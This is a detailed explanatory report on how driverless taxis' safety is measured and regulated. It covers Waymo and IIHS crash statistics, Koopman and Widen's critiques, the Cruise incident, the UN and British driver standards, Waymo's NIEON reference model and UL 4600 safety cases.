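By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with those in police records from the areas where they operate. It leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, and includes crashes that were somebody else's fault.

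| Outcome | Waymo vehicles per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Only the injury benchmark includes an allowance for unreported human crashes. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

The first row is based on three crashes, compared with about 58 expected from the benchmark. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Seven crashes injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93, and the same calculation gives a reduction of 84% to 97%. The smallest reduction in injury crashes, 48%, was for rear-end collisions.

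The figures combine every version of Waymo's software since its driverless service began. Waymo explains that dividing the miles between versions would make the results less certain. Combining them is reasonable for measuring the programme as a whole, but it makes the record weaker evidence about the version on the road today. Seven pedestrian crashes are also too few to divide into useful groups, so the record cannot be used to tell whether the taxis are worse at detecting people in wheelchairs.

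Waymo says its cars have not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant finding about deaths. Its other evidence is a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In the simulation, its system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

### An independent check

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the insurers' institute IIHS compared Waymo vehicles with human drivers, using about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. They read the reports of 736 crashes from several companies and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police, instead of adding unreported crashes to the human figures. They judged that 159 crashes met this standard, 64 of which involved a Waymo vehicle without a human driver.

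Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. This is a 68% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. For injury crashes, the overall reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure.

This agreement is reassuring because the two benchmarks differ so much. For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Waymo adds unreported crashes and concentrates on the busy districts its taxis serve, whereas Teoh and colleagues used police reports for the whole urban area. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes there is large by both methods, at 90% by its own and 76% by theirs.

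The independent data include too few pedestrian and cyclist crashes for a precise comparison with human drivers. With one qualifying pedestrian crash, the interval for the ratio runs from 0.03 to 1.69, so the pedestrian crash rate might be far lower than for human drivers or somewhat higher. Three cyclist crashes gave a ratio of 1.19, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69.

The vehicles in the study had no fatal crashes, but this is weak evidence too. Human drivers in the same places had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, a fleet would average 1.1 involvements in 50 million miles and would have none about one time in three. Over Waymo's 271 million miles, it would average about six, and a fleet with half that rate would average three, a difference that chance alone could easily hide.

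Nearly half of the crashed Waymo taxis in the study were empty, which helps explain why Waymo's taxis had fewer injury crashes. A reduction for this reason is a benefit if an empty taxi replaces one with a driver in it, but it is not evidence of better driving. Waymo replies that airbag deployments, which do not depend on whether anyone is aboard, fell by a similar amount.

No comparable figures exist for Waymo's competitors. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo reports its mileage voluntarily.

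Some critics reject human driving as the benchmark. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) favours public transport as the benchmark and cites an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit passengers. On that rough comparison, a taxi that cut deaths by 82% would still be nearly twice as dangerous as a bus. Whether a taxi service saves lives therefore depends partly on how its passengers would otherwise have travelled.

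### Harm that moves to other people

Koopman and Widen accept that positive risk balance is necessary but deny that it is sufficient, partly because total harm can fall while some people become less safe. Their deliberately extreme example is a technology that halves road deaths but whose victims are all children getting on or off school buses.

The taxi fleet could do something similar on a smaller scale. Suppose human drivers covering its 50 million miles a year would hit a wheelchair user once every ten years, and the taxis would hit one every four. Wheelchair users would then face two and a half times the risk they face from human drivers, even though the fleet has half as many serious pedestrian collisions overall. Koopman and Widen cite a European Commission report on the ethics of automated vehicles, which recommends that no category of road user should face more harm than before,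 as wheelchair users would here.

The operator would probably not discover this from its crash record, because one collision in four years is too few to show a trend. It would have to test the detector directly on wheelchair users, children, road workers and any other group that the training data might underrepresent, which positive risk balance gives it no reason to do.

### Negligence in a single event

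The law judges most conduct one event at a time. Koopman and Widen point out that a driver who runs a red light while drunk and causes a crash is guilty even after 40 years of perfect driving. They want courts to hold an automated driver to the same standard as a human one. Under this approach, a company whose taxi ran a red light and killed somebody could not defend itself by showing that its fleet had halved the death rate.

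They are also wary of safety records that leave out crashes in which the other driver was mainly to blame. A taxi that keeps braking for no visible reason may never be legally at fault when cars hit it from behind, but it still causes collisions. They therefore want automated vehicles to do better than human drivers on both at-fault crashes and crashes overall.

Waymo's taxis appear to be rear-ended less often than human-driven cars. Teoh and colleagues estimated that the rate was 40% lower, although the interval around that estimate just includes no difference.

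A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 is a clear test of the argument. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but struck her. It stopped, lost track of her, and pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise ended its driverless service that month.

An average would barely reflect what went wrong. The taxi had already hit her when it began to pull over, so a crash count would be the same if the taxi had stayed where it was. Under a method such as Waymo's, which records only the worst injury in each crash, the dragging would not have changed the entry if the first impacts had already injured her seriously. Because Cruise did not publish its mileage, outsiders also could not calculate whether its taxis were safer than human drivers overall.

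Judged as a single event, the failure is obvious, because a careful driver who has just hit someone does not move the car before finding out where that person is. Koopman and Widen report that the company tried to present the crash as a freak event that nobody could have foreseen. The first collision was unusual, but anyone designing a taxi for city streets can foresee that it may one day hit a pedestrian and then have to decide whether to move.

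The case also shows how a sensible rule can become dangerous when perception fails. Pulling over after a collision is usually safer than blocking a lane, but it was harmful here because the software no longer registered the person under the car.

### Losses that are not crashes

When a driverless taxi meets a situation it cannot handle, it often stops. This reduces the risk of a collision but can block a fire engine. San Francisco's emergency services had reported 55 cases of driverless taxis interfering with their work by August 2023, and the fire department's count later rose to 74. Koopman and Widen note that nobody definitively showed that any of these cases harmed a person. Eleven of the 74 took place in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district, though this may simply reflect how many emergency calls come from there.

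The problem continued as the fleets grew. In July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of such interference. According to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026), the letter described vehicles that drove into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison told companies to fix the problem quickly and said NHTSA would call them to meetings by the end of the month.

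Morrison called the failure a "functional insufficiency", a term from ISO 21448. The letter named no companies or incidents and gave no rate. NHTSA treated a kind of behaviour as a danger to the public whether or not it had led to a crash.

A positive risk balance could in principle include these losses. At its limit, the taxi fleet prevents one pedestrian death every two years compared with human drivers. Suppose it also causes 100 more ambulance delays a year than human drivers would, and each delay has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a death. The extra delays would then kill one person a year on average, twice as many as the fleet saves. The 1 in 100 figure is invented. A real one would be hard to estimate because a patient who dies after a delay might have died anyway, but a company that counts only collisions in effect assumes the chance is zero.

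Relying on an average also assumes that failures are independent, which is less likely when every taxi runs the same software. Koopman and Widen describe a line of stranded taxis in San Francisco that one report attributed to an overloaded mobile network. An earthquake or a faulty update could affect hundreds of vehicles at once. A fleet can have an excellent record for years before such an event, so its record is of little use in predicting how bad the event would be.

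### A different definition of safety

In their second 2024 paper, Koopman and Widen propose to rewrite the basic definitions. A system would be acceptably safe if a safety case showed that it met every safety constraint, meaning any limit that the people affected place on its risk or on other aspects of the system. The main changes are these:

| Term | Usual meaning | Proposed meaning |
|---|---|---|
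| Loss or harm | Injury to people, and in some standards damage to property or the environment | Any adverse outcome, including wider costs to society |
| Risk | Probability of harm combined with its severity | Probability of a loss, or a pattern of losses, combined with its importance to those affected |
| Scope of the safety case | A given environment | Whatever the vehicle meets, including conditions outside its intended domain |

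Positive risk balance would be one possible constraint among several, and so would the absence of unreasonable risk, which is how ISO 26262 defines safety. A vehicle could therefore meet that definition and still not be acceptably safe.

For the taxis, the constraints might include fewer serious collisions than human drivers have, no increase in risk for wheelchair users, and a rule to clear the lane when a fire engine approaches with its siren on. The lane-clearing rule is easier to test than a general duty not to obstruct emergency services, but the taxi still relies on learned perception to recognise the fire engine.

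The proposal leaves open who decides which constraints count. Residents, fire departments, passengers and manufacturers will want different constraints, some of which may conflict. Koopman and Widen also accept that a constraint can make a system less safe overall. If rolling slowly through stop signs at empty junctions prevented rear-end collisions, they would still require vehicles to stop. They present their definitions as the start of a discussion.

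### Combining the measures, and the cost of waiting

Supporters of driverless cars worry that attention to single events will hold back a technology that saves lives. Smart Cities Dive quotes Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of US state highway safety offices, as saying that regulators and the public should rely on data from millions of miles instead of reacting to one viral video. This is a good reason not to infer a fleet's crash rate from the Cruise case, but it does not justify leaving a known fault in place.

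An average helps in deciding whether a fleet should be on the road at all, and single events help in deciding what its operator must repair or restrict. Koopman and Widen's criteria combine both kinds of evidence. They require a positive risk balance under comparable conditions, no transfer of risk to vulnerable groups, almost no negligent driving, and a separate check on the risk from each kind of behaviour. They also cover compliance with industry standards and ethical questions such as who is accountable for a crash.

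Every extra condition may delay release, and delaying a system that is already safer than human drivers allows harm it could have prevented. Kalra and Groves modelled this trade-off for the RAND Corporation in 2017. According to Waymo's summary, they found that releasing a slightly safer system early could prevent more harm than waiting years for a much safer one.

The taxi operator could release its fleet now, with 2.5 serious pedestrian collisions a year, and reduce that to one a year after two more years of work. Or it could wait two years and release the improved version. During the wait, human drivers would cause ten serious collisions where the taxis would have caused five. Waiting would therefore add five victims, and later improvements would never make up for them, because both plans end with the same system.

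This argument assumes that early release does not slow the improvement and that the estimate of 2.5 is right. A bad crash could slow the improvement by shutting the service down, as happened to Cruise. If the true figure were 7.5, early release would cause five additional serious collisions in two years instead of preventing five. An operator with only a few million test miles cannot tell whether the figure is 2.5 or 7.5 by counting collisions. Koopman and Widen add that the people who bear the risk of an early release are not necessarily the people who benefit from it later.

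The operator can also choose a partial release. If its detector is poor at detecting wheelchair users, it could keep the taxis out of hospital districts until it has retrained and tested the model. If those districts account for a tenth of the fleet's safety benefit, the restriction gives up one prevented collision every four years, whereas holding back the whole fleet would give up ten over the same period.

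## The competent and careful driver

Courts applying traffic law mostly judge a few seconds of driving rather than a fleet's crash record over millions of miles. If a driverless taxi hits a woman in a wheelchair, a court can disregard the fleet's annual crash figures and consider whether a competent and careful human driver in the same situation would have hit her too.

Under Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below the standard of a competent and careful driver, and one test of dangerous driving is whether it falls far below that standard. Inexperience is no excuse in a claim for damages. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner on her third lesson hit a lamp post and injured her instructor, and the Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent driver. On the same principle, a company could not defend how its self-driving taxi drove by saying that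 the software was new.

### Average, careful and ideal drivers

The average driver's performance is calculated across all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. A careful driver is sober, watches the road and keeps to a sensible speed, but still needs about a second to react. An ideal driver would notice everything and react at once, which nobody can do.

UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule on automated lane keeping, includes a simple model of a careful driver. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a danger and 0.75 seconds to start braking, and reaches full braking (0.774 g) 0.6 seconds later. The model is meant for motorways, but its figures give a rough idea of how far different drivers would travel before stopping for a pedestrian. The delay used for the taxi is illustrative.

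| Driver | Speed | Delay before braking | Distance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at a phone for two seconds | 30 mph | 3.15 s | 58 m |
| Attentive | 30 mph | 1.15 s | 31 m |
| Attentive, slowed down for a crowded pavement | 20 mph | 1.15 s | 18 m |
| Driverless taxi | 30 mph | 0.3 s | 20 m |

The person who slowed down stops in a shorter distance than the taxi, despite reacting almost a second later. Much of careful driving is anticipation of this kind, which a model of emergency braking leaves out.

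### A computer driver with a human's duty of care

*A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2023) is the best-known proposal to apply this standard to software. The law would treat the system as a "computer driver" that owes other people the same duty of care as a human driver. After each crash that an automated vehicle caused, a court would compare its behaviour with that of an attentive and unimpaired person. If the computer driver did as well, nobody would be liable for its driving. If it did worse, the manufacturer would pay, since software has no money and cannot be punished.

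Their main reason is that a product liability claim over a design defect may require experts to examine the software and propose a better design, which few injured people can afford. A negligence claim needs only evidence of what the vehicle did and what a careful person would have done. The lawyer for the woman in the wheelchair could rely on a video of the crash and would not have to retrain a pedestrian detector.

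The proposal also changes which precaution counts. Under the Hand formula, the operator could leave out its second sensor because the sensor cost more than the harm it would avert. A careful driver's precaution is to press the brake, which takes almost no effort. The operator would therefore be liable whenever an attentive person would have braked in time, no matter how much it would have cost to make the taxi do the same.

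Liability alone might not make the operator buy the sensor. Suppose an attentive driver would have avoided two of the fleet's 2.5 serious pedestrian collisions a year. The operator would pay £500,000 for each of those two, or £5 million over five years. The sensor would cost £2 million and reduce that bill by at most £1.25 million, so paying the victims would be cheaper. The operator would still have to fit the sensor under the ALARP test with a disproportion factor of 3.

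In Great Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to pay people injured by an insured vehicle that was driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim does not have to prove that the vehicle drove badly. British law and the UN rules apply the competent and careful driver standard mainly before release, when regulators decide whether a vehicle may drive itself.

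### The UN rules

The UN's vehicle forum approved two versions of its rules on automated driving systems in June 2026. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, which recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to put it into its own law.

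The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British consultation paper, quotes the driver standard, which requires the system, "as a general concept", to be no less safe than "a competent and careful human driver". UN News reports that manufacturers must also show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that, under the draft global regulation, the manufacturer's safety case had to show that any residual risk was below the unreasonable level.

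Regulation No. 157 defined unreasonable risk as a higher risk than that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. Without such a comparison, "unreasonable" is hard to define. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a proposal by SAE International, an engineering standards body, for deciding when manufacturers must treat a performance problem as an unreasonable risk. A problem would count only if its frequency and severity "present an unreasonable risk" in the system's operational design domain. The test is circular, but it makes clear that one odd manoeuvre would not be enough.

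The words "as a general concept" matter because the rules contain few pass-or-fail tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release. The manufacturer therefore has to explain what a competent and careful driver would do. Under draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a company can compare its system with a reference driver, such as a simulated person, check it against a list of careful behaviours, or do both. The guidance favours neither approach, but it calls for companies to take account of national differences and to choose and process any data on human drivers appropriately.

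This flexibility suits a standard that has to cover many countries and kinds of vehicle. But two companies could choose different reference drivers, and a taxi that outperforms one might not outperform the other.

The binding regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that it would adopt the regulation unless more than a fifth of the parties objected within six months. If too few object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027. A vote on the guidance could follow in March, so approval authorities may have to apply the driver standard for about two months without agreed guidance on what it means.

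Twelve parties, including the United States, China and the European Union, established the global template by consensus on 24 June 2026, while three others abstained (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). It does not yet bind the taxi operator in the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) states that each country is expected to start incorporating some or all of the template, or to explain in writing why it cannot.

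Regulators are still working out what the rules should require of AI. In December 2025, two industry associations proposed clarifying the draft template's statement on the use of artificial intelligence. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists end-to-end AI systems among the topics for a second phase of work, with proposals due by January 2029. In October 2026, Japan suggested identifying the problems with such systems before deciding whether they need their own requirements. It was concerned that their decisions are hard to inspect or reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the cause of a crash.

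The Netherlands proposed that regulators audit how a company manages its data, training, testing and updates, instead of testing each model. One stated advantage is that a company would not need a new approval for each model update. This would make monthly retraining practical, but an audit of the process cannot show that June's detector recognises people in wheelchairs as well as May's did.

### The British safety principles

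The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to publish a statement of safety principles and use it when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. The Act therefore combines the driver standard with a form of positive risk balance.

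The Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart had considered three possible standards before the Act.

| Standard | What the taxi operator would have to show |
|---|---|
| As safe as a competent and careful driver | The taxis drive as well as a good human driver would |
| As safe as a driver who does not cause a fault accident | The taxis do not cause collisions through their own fault |
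| Safer overall than the average driver | The fleet has fewer than five serious pedestrian collisions a year |

All respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. The joint report with the Scottish Law Commission also covers the view that all three standards are too low, and how fairly each would distribute risk. The commissions left the choice to ministers. When the previous government proposed the first standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

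The Department for Transport chose the same standard in the draft principles it published on 17 June 2026. The Act allows a higher standard, but the department argued that nobody had defined one. People who described a better-than-careful driver mostly listed the same behaviours as for a careful one. The department also wanted to match the UN rules and expected extra requirements to delay vehicles that could make the roads safer.

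Some respondents called the standard unambitious for machines that do not get tired or distracted. Others compared cars with trains and aircraft, where the public expects much more. In the Department for Transport's summary of an earlier call for evidence, critics objected that nobody has a practical, proven method for comparing automated vehicles with human drivers at scale. Some of these critics would first check whether the company had followed good engineering practice, and compare crash rates once there was enough data. Other respondents defended the standard as a balance between safety and early release, and one warned that people might drive more aggressively around overcautious vehicles.

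Participants in workshops commissioned by the department found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous, but accepted it more readily once they understood that it meant better than average. They described careful driving as behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, rather than as a crash rate. The department also defined the standard by behaviour and rejected a numerical target, because British fleets are too small to produce reliable crash statistics and no crash count is available when the government has to decide whether to authorise a vehicle.

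Most of the ten draft principles therefore describe behaviour, including obeying traffic law, responding to hazards proactively and driving predictably. Principle 6 adds that automated vehicles should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users. This would apply to a fleet that halved collisions overall but hit more wheelchair users. None of the 65 organisations that answered the call for evidence was a disability group, so the government had little direct advice on how to check for this.

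Under Principle 10, comparisons with human drivers should use data representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, driving in similar places and circumstances. The benchmarks in Waymo's published crash comparison would not meet this description, because they include drunk and distracted drivers on American roads.

Consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026, and the final principles may differ from it.

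### Testing behaviour

Britain's driving test agency and its vehicle approval authority adapted the framework that examiners use to assess learner drivers into a set of competencies for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a stricter standard for automated lane keeping, which would compare the system with a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

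A human driving test can be short because examiners can take a lot for granted. A British learner reads a number plate from 20 metres and then drives for about 40 minutes. No examiner checks whether the learner can recognise a pedestrian in a carnival costume, because anyone with normal eyesight can. A vehicle that relies on a learned detector might drive perfectly for the same 40 minutes and still fail to recognise that pedestrian. The Department for Transport assumes that if each vehicle behaves like a careful driver, the fleet will be as safe as careful drivers. For learned components, that assumption is only as reliable as the sample of situations in which someone has checked their behaviour.

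An operator can measure some careful behaviour without waiting for crashes. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research to the UN working group based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from an American study of everyday driving. Following distance distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Time to collision, which estimates how soon two vehicles would hit each other at their current speeds, scored 0.832. An operator could monitor both measures daily, although they depend on the taxi detecting the other road user.

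### Waymo's simulated driver

Waymo has built a detailed reference driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". The simulated driver is never drunk, tired or looking away when danger develops. Few real people are always this attentive, so NIEON is a stricter standard than the average driver, although it still has human reaction times.

A fixed reaction time works poorly in real traffic because danger often develops gradually. For example, a car edging out of a side road may be about to stop or about to pull out. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström et al., 2022) therefore presents a model in which response timing depends on surprise. A driver who expects the car to wait responds once there is strong enough evidence that it won't. That evidence builds up almost at once if the car shoots out, but more slowly if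 it creeps forward. The paper fits a simple version of the model to how people responded in real crashes and near-crashes.

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System Using a Human Driver Behavior Reference Model in Reconstructed Fatal Collisions*, Scanlon and colleagues (2022) simulated 16 fatal crashes in which one driver had to respond to a conflict someone else had started. They replaced that driver with NIEON, a simulated human driver, and, in separate simulations, with Waymo's system.

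| | Crashes avoided | Reduction in serious injury risk |
|---|---|---|
| NIEON | 10 of 16 (62.5%) | 84% |
| Waymo's system | 12 of 16 (75%) | 93% |

NIEON's result shows that the comparison is demanding, since an attentive driver would have avoided most of these deaths even though someone else created the danger. Waymo's system did better, but it avoided only two more crashes, and Waymo ran the simulations itself.

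Waymo also uses NIEON to set an acceptance criterion for new software. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano et al., 2022) describes the method. Engineers collect situations in which another road user's action requires urgent braking or steering, drawing on human crashes, the company's own test driving and expert knowledge of the area where the cars will operate. They simulate each situation with sensor data that is either recorded on roads or test tracks or generated by computer, and compare the system's collisions and serious injury risk with NIEON's.

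The team applied the method to Waymo's services in San Francisco and Phoenix. They report that their collection of scenarios converges over time on a representative set for a given operating area. This is plausible for the movements of road users, because a car can pull out or a pedestrian can step into the road in only a limited number of ways. It is less plausible for their appearance, because the same pedestrian could be wearing a black coat, a costume or reflective strips, and a learned detector may recognise her in only two of the three.

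The method is also limited to dangers that other people create. A taxi that passes a stopped school bus, or pulls over with someone underneath it, creates the danger itself. Its engineers need different tests to find such behaviour.

### Mistakes no attentive person would make

The road worker's reflective strips make her more visible to a human driver but less visible to the taxi's detector. If the taxi hits her, a court applying Koopman and Widen's rule would easily find negligence, because almost any attentive person would have braked. Nobody would need to explain why the detector failed or show that a better one was possible. Negligence is therefore easier to prove when the detector misses something a human would easily see, even if the failure puzzles engineers.

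A regulator would find the same failure harder to catch before release. The comparison with NIEON reveals it only if one of the scenarios includes reflective strips at night. Even then, a comparison of totals could hide it. Suppose engineers run 1,000 scenarios with these results:

| | NIEON avoids a collision | NIEON collides |
|---|---|---|
| **Taxi avoids a collision** | 890 | 50 |
| **Taxi collides** | 10 | 50 |

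The taxi has 60 collisions and the simulated person has 100, but in ten scenarios the taxi hits someone whom an attentive person would have avoided. Under the driver standard, these ten collisions matter most, and the 50 collisions that only the taxi avoided do not excuse them. A regulator could require companies to report each such case and either correct it or restrict where the taxis drive.

The standard also applies to the decision to drive. A person who knows they see badly at night is careless if they drive then, however quickly they brake when they notice someone. Similarly, an operator that knows about the strips is careless if it keeps sending taxis past roadworks after dark, even if each taxi responds perfectly to everything it detects. Principle 9 of the British draft covers this by requiring vehicles to recognise their limits and operate only within them. That requirement is difficult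 to apply to weaknesses that nobody has discovered.

### Whether better sensors should raise the bar

The taxi can sometimes do much better than any person. Suppose it is travelling at 30 miles an hour when a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead. On the figures above, an attentive driver would hit her at about 22 miles an hour, while the taxi could stop in 20 metres. If the taxi detects her late and hits her at 15 miles an hour, it has done better than a careful person but much worse than it could have.

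Compared only with a human driver, the taxi has done nothing wrong. That is hard to accept if its lidar detected her immediately and the software did not act on the signal. American negligence law offers one answer, because courts can take a person's unusual skill or knowledge into account. A doctor who recognises a patient's rare symptom cannot ignore it just because most doctors would have missed it. By analogy, a court could require a taxi to act on whatever its sensors had detected.

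But this could discourage companies from fitting good sensors. A company whose taxi had only cameras might escape liability for the same collision because the taxi never had the information, while the company that bought lidar would have to pay. A standard based on what a reasonably equipped taxi could detect would avoid this, but courts would again have to compare designs and costs, which Koopman and Widen wanted to spare injured people.

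The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation, would instead use statistics to raise the requirement. In comments on draft rules for automated vehicles, it called for acceptance criteria stricter than the safety level in recent accident data for the same service or area, so that automated driving would help meet Europe's road safety targets rather than preserve current casualty rates. Such a rule would reward better sensing without requiring a separate judgement about each crash, but operators of small fleets would have trouble proving that they met it.

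Regulators could also keep the careful human driver as a minimum and use the ALARP test for improvements beyond it. Using a lidar signal that the taxi already receives might need only a software change, so the cost would rarely be grossly disproportionate to the harm averted. Fitting lidar to a fleet that has none would be a harder case. The British Act's wording, "equivalent to, or higher than", allows the minimum to be raised later. The department's consultation cites a survey by DG Cities, a research consultancy, which found that a standard above the careful driver could significantly increase public support.

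## The safety case: UL 4600 and Waymo's release criteria

Whichever standard applies to the taxi operator, somebody has to judge whether its evidence is good enough. The operator has test miles, track trials, simulations and crash reports, but none of these alone shows that the taxis are safe. A safety case is a written argument from such evidence to a conclusion about safety. The new UN rules on automated driving rely on a safety case, and UL 4600, a voluntary American standard, gives criteria for assessing one.

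Other industries used safety cases long before carmakers did. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023), which describes Waymo's approach, notes that industries have often adopted them for first-of-a-kind technology or after disasters such as the Piper Alpha oil platform fire.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Fratrik and Nneji (2020) match each part of a safety case to a question: "What does safe mean?" for claims, "Why do we think it's safe?" for arguments, and "Where's the data?" for evidence. Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top divided into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a test result or document to support it directly.

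Suppose the taxi fleet has been running for just over a year, and the operator wants to install the detector it trained in June. The operator's main claim is that taxis with this detector pose no unreasonable risk to pedestrians on lit city streets. A very short safety case might divide that claim into four smaller ones, again with illustrative evidence.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Known weakness |
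|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The fleet has fewer than one serious pedestrian collision per 20 million miles | A fleet exactly at that limit would have only a 5% chance of driving 60 million miles without one | 60 million miles without a serious pedestrian collision | The miles come from 14 earlier monthly versions |
| 2. No group of pedestrians faces more risk than human drivers would pose | The detector finds people in each group early enough for the taxi to stop | Track trials with wheelchair users, children and road workers | There may be groups that nobody thought to test |
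| 3. The taxis stay within their operational design domain | The map excludes unlit roads, and the taxis stop if snow begins | Map checks and trials in artificial snow | A taxi that stops in its lane may block an ambulance |
| 4. The operator will notice quickly if claims 1 to 3 are wrong | Late detections are far more common than collisions, so they give early warning | Weekly data from the fleet | The fleet cannot report people it never detects |

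The argument is missing a step. Claim 1 is about the June detector, but its evidence comes from earlier versions. The operator therefore also needs to claim that the June detector is at least as safe as the versions used for the 60 million miles. It could support this claim by running the May and June detectors on the same recordings and repeating the track trials. If the June detector misses more wheelchair users than the May one, claim 1 loses much of its support, even though the mileage figure is accurate.

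The extra claim is about how far to trust the evidence, not how dangerous the taxis are. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) cites several methods for structuring safety cases that separate arguments about risk from arguments about confidence. The separation is useful for learned components because retraining often affects confidence first. When the operator first installs a new detector, nobody knows whether the risk has gone up or down.

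### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 was first published in April 2020. Philip Koopman, one of its main contributors, told Mobility Engineering in *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, "We're not standardizing the product." A company chooses its own technology and tests, and the standard covers the quality of the safety argument it builds from them. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is still current. It added driverless trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

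Koopman and Widen set out UL 4600's central definitions. A vehicle is "safe" if its remaining risk is acceptable "as defined by the safety case". "Acceptable" means sufficient to achieve the overall risk level that the safety case determines. Both definitions depend on the safety case, which the company writes, so the company decides what "safe" means and then has to defend its decision.

UL (2023) lists the level of risk that society will accept as outside the standard's scope, along with liability and ethics. The taxi operator could set its limit at one serious pedestrian collision per 20 million miles, or at one per 8 million, which would be worse than human drivers. No number in UL 4600 rules out the second limit, but the operator would have to put its reasons in writing, where an assessor could challenge them and a court might later read them.

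Much of UL 4600 consists of lists of points, called prompt elements, that the writer of a safety case has to consider. They fall into five categories: mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended, and pitfalls (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024, *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*). The standard's scope includes situations such as a fire where a crowd has spilled into the street, hoses are on the ground, traffic lights are out and injured people are calling driverless taxis to take them to hospital.

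A company can exclude such a situation from the vehicle's operational design domain, but it must then argue that the exclusion does not create an unacceptable risk. UL gives the example of a vehicle that is not meant to drive in snow. Unforecast snow may still fall during a trip, so the company argues that the vehicle can stop in its lane. It must also show with evidence that snow is rare enough where the vehicle operates for the occasional stopped vehicle to be acceptable.

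These lists let a new company learn about dangers that surprised other companies. They cannot include a danger that nobody has encountered, and UL describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

UL 4600 also highly recommends adding up the risks of the whole system, which ISO 26262 does not explicitly require. Suppose engineers find ten unrelated ways for a taxi to hit a pedestrian, each of which would cause one serious collision per 100 million miles. Each risk is a fifth of the operator's limit, so a reviewer who considers each one separately might accept them all. Together they cause one serious collision per 10 million miles, which is twice the limit and no better than human drivers.

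A company can use conformance with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as part of its safety argument under UL 4600. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) combines UL 4600 with ISO 5083, which deals specifically with automated driving systems.

### Evidence about learned components

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) examined the sections on perception and machine learning in Underwriters Laboratories' *UL 4600 Voting Version December 2019* (2019), a draft almost identical to the first edition. The draft requires a company that claims its perception works acceptably to report at least the false negative rate (how often the system misses objects) and the false positive rate (how often it detects objects that aren't there), but it does not prescribe a test.

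If the taxi operator reported only its detector's overall miss rate of 1%, an assessor would not see the 40% miss rate for wheelchair users. UL lists incomplete and biased training data among the problems a safety case must address, so the assessor would have good reason to ask for the miss rate for each group.

Under Adelard's *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), the safety case must include an argument that the training data are current and represent the streets where the taxis will drive. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) sets out a method for arguments about a single learned component, in which developers state what the training data must contain.

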